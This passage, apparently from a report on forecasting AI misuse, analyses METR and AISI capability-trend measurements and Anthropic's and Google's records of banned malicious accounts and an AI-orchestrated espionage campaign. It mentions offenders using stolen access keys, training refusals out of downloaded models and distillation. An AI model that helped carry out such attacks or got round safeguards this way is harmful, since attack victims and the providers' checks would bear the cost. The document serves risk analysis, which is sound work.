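| Response to harm | Defenders respond as they did before | None in a one-way chain; a loop needs an estimate of its strength |
| New policy | There is none, or it has no effect | It alters only the links that the forecaster changes |

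## Capability curves from test results

Most AI tests are poorly suited to tracking capability growth because a percentage score can't exceed 100, so it flattens as models get close to solving the whole test, even if capability keeps growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that has no such limit in principle. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR, the research nonprofit behind the paper, has continued to publish these measurements, and many forecasts of AI capability now start from them.

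### From task results to a doubling time

The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

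p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a β of roughly 0.6 and a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours, so its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

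Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the best models of their time and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a doubling time of about 197 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

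The choice of tasks affects these numbers a good deal. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### The March 2026 correction and the end of the scale

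In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had been penalising steep curves. Every fitted curve was therefore a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January doubling times are therefore probably too short, though cutting the latest horizons by 20% would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

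A bigger problem is that the suite is almost too easy for the best models. It has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. When it recalculated as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours despite the better results, because the curve could then be steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks matter. Errors in the human times may inflate the figure by another 30% or so, though METR can't rule out anything from no effect to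 a 60% reduction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Outside critics had noticed earlier that the data was thin. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and the sample of human testers as small and biased.

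These faults affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is reassuring about human times, but METR's change of tasks had shifted the doubling time by a fifth. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

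Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2024 starts in this easier range, with GPT-4o at about 5 minutes, so the 89-day doubling time may partly reflect these easier gains. But growth did not slow once models had passed 30 minutes. METR's estimate rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which joined the series two months later.

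On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

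### When would a model reach a working month?

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 12-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings in task length, and the predicted date depends on which trend the forecaster extends.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours (50% success) | From 7 h 11 min (50%, private tasks only) | From 1.2 hours (80% success) |
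|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 337 days | 402 days | 631 days |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 497 days | 594 days | 931 days |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 747 days | 892 days | 1,399 days |

If we count from February 2026, the 12-hour column gives dates in early 2027, mid-2027 and early 2028. The last column extends the range to the end of 2029. It assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR has found to be about right.

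An error of a factor of two in the starting horizon moves the forecast date by one doubling time, or about three to six and a half months. Choosing the 2019 trend over the 2024 trend moves it by more than a year. The growth rate therefore matters more than today's exact horizon for a distant threshold, and less for a near one. The required success rate matters at least as much as either, and it depends on the crime. A 50% success rate may be enough for a fraudster who can try again tomorrow, but probably not for an intruder whom one mistake would expose.

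### The UK institute's cyber series

METR's suite is mostly software work, which is only loosely related to misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar series on hacking alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system, using skills such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that old and new models remain comparable. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

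In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which implies a factor of 5.9. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Then two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, landed well above both trends. It is hard to tell how far above, because only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can't work out at what task length its success rate would start to drop. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. AISI leaves open whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also used METR's 80% horizons to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview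 included. The agreement between the two groups' results is useful because they built their tasks separately, but Mythos Preview reached the end of both groups' scales.

The token limit understates the models' abilities, but without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, with up to 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Because this improvement came from a later version of the same model, a curve with one point per model release can miss jumps like it.

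### Has growth already begun to level off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

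That comparison gives the S-curve an advantage. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored theirs in plain minutes, so the few most recent models dominate the result. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's has two, and they scored both curves on the data used for fitting. They acknowledge all of this and present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a refutation of METR.

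They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They suppose that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in late 2024, and that each follows its own S-curve. As the first levels off, the second keeps the total growing, and the total can look exponential until the second levels off too. In the version fitted to the data, the base-model curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. Its error, 204, is much worse than that of the simple S-curve, though Ge and colleagues fitted the two differently.

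Results from later models are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is June 2025. On METR's old suite, the leading models on either side of that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December 2025 but was not among the 15 models, scored 289 minutes on that suite. Its uncertainty range reached down to 110 minutes, so this result alone was not conclusive. Opus 4.6 then scored 719 minutes on the new suite. Even its lowest alternative figure, 431 minutes without the public tasks, is about twice the ceiling. The change of suite is unlikely to explain the gap, since it raised other recent models' scores by 55% at most.

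The two-technology version is harder to judge because it predicts a plateau only from mid-2026. Until then it roughly follows METR's old seven-month trend, which would have given about 4 hours in February 2026, a third of what Opus 4.6 achieved. The continued exponential growth in METR's November update is further evidence against this version.

A plateau may still come. The simple S-curve probably puts its midpoint too close to the date of the forecast, as Sandberg and colleagues' fits to a simulated outbreak did, and METR rejects logistic curves because early data can't determine the ceiling. By the same argument, the good fit of an exponential doesn't show when growth will end. Ge and colleagues are right that this depends on whether another advance as big as reasoning arrives, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to past horizons.

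### A linked model inside the capability stage

Forecasters can also model what drives the curve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the time horizon depend on computing power ("compute"). This is a small linked model, and both of the quantities it links, compute and time horizon, belong to the capability stage.

They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when this product rises by 1%, then

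growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and ideas get harder to find as the field advances. In the long run this gives

growth of efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

where r measures how well experiments pay off. If training and experiments keep their shares of total research compute, the two formulas combine into

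growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

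The forecast departs from a plain exponential only if compute growth slows, and OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown from about 2028. Under those projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than on the exponential trend. The delay is greater for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

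The weak point is the assumption that compute causes the growth, which two steady trends can't establish. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log horizon within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. This is better evidence than the two trends, but it comes from only two families, and there were signs of diminishing returns. If returns do diminish, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

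If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the drop in doubling time from 197 to 89 days requires compute to have grown 2.2 times as fast as before. But METR found evidence of another driver when it spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Whitfill and colleagues had assumed this would not happen, and said that their model would hold only until AI began to speed up research without extra compute.

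The finding is hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The finding also concerns only one company and an index other than the time horizon. Still, a forecaster who uses the compute model today should treat its delays as conditional on AI contributing little to AI research, which looks increasingly doubtful.

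### How late evaluators notice a threshold

A threshold forecast gives the date when a model is expected to cross the threshold, but evaluators may not notice until later. Bova, Di Stefano and Han simulated this problem in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), using a theoretical model of testing over time. In their simulations, poor testing either biases estimates of how dangerous AI systems are or makes evaluators slower to notice that a system has crossed a threshold. They identify two causes of poor testing: uncertainty about how capabilities develop and competition between AI companies.

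On an exponential trend, the first failure turns into the second:

lag = doubling time × log₂(true horizon / measured horizon)

If evaluators measure only half of a model's true time horizon, they will notice that it has crossed a threshold one doubling time late, which is 89 days on METR's fastest trend and 197 on its slowest. If they measure 70% of it, they will be 46 or 101 days late. Faster growth shortens the delay, but the model will be just as far past the threshold when they notice.

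Testing adds further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and by mid-2026 it had not published horizons for several strong models, including GPT-5.5. Companies also have models that the public never sees. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and was using internally. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in training, its developer keeps it in-house for three months, and an outside evaluator then takes two weeks to test it. At a doubling time of 89 days, the best horizon will have more than doubled before anyone outside the company has measured the model.

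### What a capability curve leaves out

Even an accurate, timely curve describes test performance, and work outside the test tends to be messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for coding agents on real research tasks at the company. Between March and October 2026, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these four numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, close to the test-based trends, but both horizons are far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 had reached on tests in February.

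At 80% success there is almost no growth. The same calculation gives 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although this extrapolates the curve well beyond the tasks that OpenAI measured. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and he concludes that the charts mislead about both the level and the pace of progress. On OpenAI's figures he seems right about the level, but the pace depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Offenders' tasks may be more or less messy than AI research, and nobody has a comparable series for them.

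The curve also doesn't measure when criminals will have access to a capability or how many people would want to use it against others. A criminal can't use a capability that exists only inside Anthropic unless he steals it. When he gets something equivalent depends on release decisions and on how long downloadable models take to catch up. Researchers who build risk estimates on scores from security tests such as Cybench and BountyBench have to get the date of access and the number of willing attackers from other sources.

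Most of the tests don't include defences. AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A real intruder has to get in first, and then avoid security staff who may notice him and shut him out. AISI is adding active defences to its new ranges, which should make the tests more like real attacks. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so a rise in the cyber horizon doesn't by itself determine whether successful attacks will become more or less common.

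## Records of deployment and misuse

Forecasters have to get dates of access and numbers of attackers from records of deployment and misuse. But most deployment figures cover ordinary users, and most misuse figures cover offenders whom a provider happened to catch.

### Who has access

User counts are the most familiar measure of deployment. Bengio and colleagues report at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, which is a good measure of exposure to accidental harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of conversational AI and self-harm in which estimated incidents rose between two periods but use rose much faster, so harm per use fell. Dividing incidents by use is less informative for deliberate misuse, because another 100 million users from schools and offices would probably include few fraudsters, and ten skilled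 extortionists could sign up without visibly changing the total.

The US Census Bureau originally asked firms in its survey whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it widened the question to cover any business function. More firms said yes to the wider question, so a trend fitted across both versions would overstate growth in AI use. Forecasters can fit a trend within each version, but to join them they need an estimate of how much the new wording increased the share of firms saying yes. The survey covers only legitimate firms, so it does not measure AI use by criminal groups such as extortion gangs.

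A third measure is the delay before models with downloadable weights match the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI and AISI both estimate this delay at months rather than years. If capability grows exponentially, the delay follows the same formula as evaluators' lag in noticing a threshold, so an open model with half the time horizon of the best closed one is one doubling time behind. A shorter delay doesn't always mean a smaller capability gap. When AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, the implied delay for a twofold gap shrank by the same amount, although open models had not caught up at all.

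The open-weight delay is the best of the three measures for estimating when people who intend harm will gain access to a capability. Once they have the weights, no provider can ban them, and they can train away the model's refusals. The estimate is best treated as a rough latest date, since offenders often gain access sooner by using the closed model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked with stolen access keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The open-weight date can also be too early, because equal test scores do not guarantee equal usefulness and large models need expensive hardware.

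Restricting a closed model seems to delay access. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies. All but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception involved the Fable or Mythos class and was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic may have missed well-hidden misuse, but it detected no cyberattacks using its strongest models, which is consistent with the restrictions and safeguards on them working.

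### How adoption spreads

Access doesn't mean use. August Dvorak designed a keyboard in 1932 that was more efficient than QWERTY, and it never caught on. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, retell that story in a survey of models descended from the one that Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass divided adopters into innovators, who take up a product on their own initiative, and imitators, who follow other users:

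dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p is the strength of innovation and q is the strength of imitation. Dividing both sides by (1 − F) gives the hazard rate, p + qF, which is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. It starts at p and rises as more people use the product. The number of adopters is F times the size of the potential market, m. New adoptions peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm.

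Suppose criminals adopt a new AI tool as the Bass diffusion model predicts, with an innovation coefficient p = 0.02 and an imitation coefficient q = 1 per year. After one year 3% of the eventual adopters have it, after two years 12%, after three years 28% and after four years 53%. New adoptions peak after 3.8 years. An analyst who looks for a surge in the first year will find almost nothing, even though all potential users will eventually adopt the tool.

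The main difficulty is estimating m, the size of the potential market. As with the logistic curve, this ceiling is hard to infer from early data, and there are no market surveys of potential extortionists. The ceiling may also rise as tools become easier to use. Langrené and colleagues describe extensions for changing prices and for successive generations of a product, both relevant to AI models. Another extension lets adopters drop out and become potential adopters again, which fits fraudsters who lose an account and may open another. If users in the example drop out at a rate of 0.5 a year, adoption levels off at about 52% of the potential market instead of 100%. A provider can therefore lower this level by banning accounts faster, even if the bans don't deter anyone permanently.

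### GATE and effective compute

In a basic Bass curve, adoption depends on time and on other adopters, and the quality of the product is fixed. By contrast, in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, the share of work that AI can do depends on *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. GATE starts with the largest training run and adds an allowance for the capability that an AI model gains from using more computation when it runs.

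Below a threshold C₀, the share of labour tasks that AI can automate stays at its initial value f₀. Above the threshold it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C/C₀) / Δ

Δ is the "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases in compute between the threshold and full automation (f = 1). Suppose f₀ is 10%. With a gap of 4, every tenfold increase automates another 22.5% of tasks, and with a gap of 8 it automates another 11.25%. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, getting from the threshold to full automation takes four years with the smaller gap and eight with the larger. Epoch AI considers the gap very uncertain and lets users of the model choose from a wide range.

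Compute also determines how much work AI does on each automated task. GATE calculates this by dividing the compute assigned to a task by the compute that one "digital worker" needs for it. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more compute, which allows further automation.

This is a linked model in the sense used earlier, and it shows one way to connect capability to deployment. It is optimistic because it assumes a single planner who deploys AI wherever the benefits exceed the costs. It therefore omits delays from hesitant managers and sales cycles, though it does include a cost for building up capital. Epoch AI lists other simplifications, including a fixed set of tasks, no distinction between manual and mental work, and no separate role for training data.

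GATE models automation, not misuse. A forecaster could adapt its formula to estimate the share of steps in a cyberattack that AI can perform, but would struggle to calibrate it. Epoch AI sets the parameter f₀ so that the model reproduces the actual share of economic output spent on computing, and nobody publishes an equivalent figure for crime. The planner in GATE also has different motives from an offender, who has to consider the chance of arrest when deciding whether to adopt AI and may be happy with the old method.

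### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public record of misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques described in the summary to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations, and the median account used AI for 16 different techniques.

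Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used the model to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Each account also received a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

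Other measures in the study changed much less. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the technique counts that the researchers single out changed by between 6% and 12%. If many accounts had scores just below the medium-risk line, a small general increase would have pushed a lot of them over it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They still believe that behaviour changed, because requests for help inside a compromised network became more common, including among less skilled actors. The shift in techniques supports their view, but it is modest.

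A larger problem is how accounts got into the sample. An offender had to use Claude, attract attention, get banned, and leave enough detail for the researchers to classify the activity. The 832 are a subset of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned in that period. People who ran downloadable models on their own machines could not appear. Long, elaborate operations leave more detail than a few suspicious questions, so the sample probably overstates the sophistication of the typical offender.

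Changes in which accounts investigators document can also create an apparent trend. Suppose they document 300 accounts in the first half of a year, 100 of them medium risk or higher. In the second half they again document 100 such accounts, but have less time for minor cases and document only 79 of those. The share that is medium risk or higher rises from 33% to 56%, although the number of dangerous actors hasn't grown. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but it can't be ruled out from the published shares. Guru and colleagues write that the number of actors is growing, but they don't give counts for the two halves, the total number of bans or the number of users. Without those figures, a forecaster can't calculate a misuse rate or its growth.

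Forecasters can't use the risk scores as the success probability in a volume model either. Risk analysts usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, to catch cases such as working malware with no known victim. They accept that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Adding the components is still sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first.

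Comparisons with later years will be even harder because the ways of finding misuse can improve. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. After the study, Anthropic updated its classifiers to find the highest-risk actors, so the next sample should contain more of them even if the population of offenders stays the same.

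### Google's 12,000 attempted uses

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines which cyber tests are worth running. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI use, along with records of ordinary attacks, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They then looked for the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, on the theory that AI matters most where it greatly reduces those requirements.

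The abstract describes the 12,000 as instances of AI involvement in "cyber incidents". The main text calls them "use attempts", which is a weaker claim, because an attempt to use AI need not have led to an attack. The dataset covers activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, by known advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced hacking groups, often working for governments) from more than 20 countries. Examples include looking up published software flaws, debugging malicious scripts and making fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

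Google could include only groups it had already identified, so its data provide little evidence about new groups or ordinary criminals. Anthropic's sample isn't limited to known groups, but it includes only cases that Anthropic detected.

Comparing the two totals also means little, because the companies define their units differently and one active group can generate hundreds of instances. Google's 12,000 instances are about 14 times Anthropic's 832 accounts, but slightly fewer than Anthropic's 13,873 observations.

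| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Banned account, with about 17 observations each on average | Instance of attempted use |
| Who can appear | Claude users whom Anthropic detected, banned and could describe in detail | Known hacking groups using Gemini |
| Change over time | Risk shares for two half-years | No counts over time |
| Best use in a forecast | Which parts of an attack offenders want help with | Which stages of an attack to test |

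Rodriguez and colleagues used their attack patterns to select 50 hacking challenges, of which Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. The score is badly out of date, but the method may stay useful for longer. Records of misuse are a reasonable guide to which capabilities to track over time, even when they are too selective to show how common misuse is.

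### One campaign, five dates

Forecasters need dates for individual cases to estimate the lag between capability and misuse, and a single case can have several relevant dates. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign. The model made mistakes, such as inventing login details.

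| Event | Date | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably between late 2024 and September 2025 | Anthropic's statement that the attack relied on features that were absent or rudimentary a year earlier |
| Access | By mid-September 2025 | The attackers were using Claude Code by then |
| First use | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic gives no start date |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic noticed suspicious activity |
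| Disclosure | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic published its account |

The dates of detection and disclosure are the most certain but the least useful for forecasting misuse. They were about two months apart, and the main investigation took ten days of that time. The lag from capability to first use could be anything from almost nothing to most of a year. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, dates the campaign to September 2025, which might be the month of the attack or the month Anthropic noticed it.

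A forecaster who treats the disclosure date as the date of use overestimates the lag by at least two months. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, capability grows by about a third in two months, so the forecaster will also overestimate how capable AI had to be before anyone misused it in this way.

Other records have longer delays. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic released its 2026 misuse report on 10 September, and it included cases from the previous December. The incident monitor behind OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) records the entire study of 832 accounts as one entry dated 3 June 2026, the day Anthropic published it. By then, the earliest activity was almost fifteen months old. Such delays make the most recent months in any misuse record look quieter than they were.

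### Estimating lags when some misuse is still unseen

Averaging the known lags from capability to first misuse tends to underestimate how long the next type of misuse will take, because the average leaves out every type that has not happened yet, and those tend to have the longest lags. Suppose researchers correctly dated three types of misuse and found lags of 6, 12 and 18 months. The average is 12 months, but that would not justify a forecast that the next type will take about a year.

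If two such types are still unseen 24 and 36 months after AI systems became capable of them, their lags are unknown but longer than 24 and 36 months. Statisticians call such observations *right-censored*. Treating 24 and 36 as completed lags would raise the average to 19.2 months, which is still too low because both lags are still growing.

The simplest solution is to assume a constant hazard rate h. An observed lag of x months then contributes h × exp(−hx) to the likelihood, the probability of the data for a given h. A type that is still unseen after x months contributes exp(−hx), the chance of waiting that long without an event. Multiplying all five contributions gives

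likelihood = h³ × exp(−96h)

because the five waiting times add up to 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 + 36 = 96 months. The likelihood is highest at h = 3/96, or about 3.1% a month. The average lag is the inverse, 96/3 = 32 months, nearly three times the original estimate. The chance that a new type of misuse occurs within a year of becoming possible is 31%. With an average lag of 12 months, it would have been 63%.

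With only three events, the 95% interval for the average lag runs from about 11 to 155 months and barely includes the first estimate of 12 months.

The *Kaplan–Meier* method does not assume a constant hazard. At each event, it reduces the share of types still unseen by the fraction of waiting types that had their first case. In the example, the share falls from 100% to 80% after 6 months, 60% after 12 and 40% after 18, and then stays there. The median time to a first case is therefore 18 months, compared with 22 months under the constant hazard. The method gives no estimate beyond 36 months because there are no data.

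The data can't distinguish a hazard that falls with time from a constant hazard and luck. All three events happened in the first 18 months, which might suggest a falling hazard, but only two types had not yet happened by then, and they were observed for a combined 24 months. A constant hazard predicts 0.75 events in that time, with a 47% chance of none. The constant-hazard model also assumes that every type happens eventually, but the data can't show whether the two remaining types are late or will never happen, perhaps because criminals have no use for them.

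Recent capabilities cause a further bias. If AI systems gained a capability 12 months ago, any observed lag between that capability and its misuse must be shorter than 12 months. Researchers who compare completed lags for capabilities from 2023 and 2025 will therefore find that misuse now follows faster, even if nothing has changed. They can remove most of this bias by including misuse that has not yet been seen for both years, provided they listed the types of misuse in advance, because a list compiled from news reports will contain mostly types that have already happened.

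Better detection also shortens the measured lag, even if offenders behave as before, because researchers can date only the first *detected* case.

### Do cyber test scores capture real risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to capability and too little to whether attackers adopt it. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A test score identifies the hazard and gives some indication of frequency, because attackers prefer tools that work. It doesn't measure consequences or the other influences on adoption, which include cost, the ability to scale up an operation, ease of use, and whether the tool helps to evade defences.

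Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT, which can write fluent emails, had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had limited attackers. They cite an earlier argument by Cormac Herley that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincing AI-written emails are may not measure how useful they are to scammers.

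Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models from 2024 or earlier with 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models complied at least 90% of the time and answered between 33% and 55% of the questions correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques but did not let complete beginners carry out whole attacks.

The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of attacks can stay the same while each attack becomes more effective, and CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. The period was also short. Adoption in the Bass example above was 3% after one year, which would not show up in national complaint data. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention gradual adoption as another possible explanation and say it would imply a later increase.

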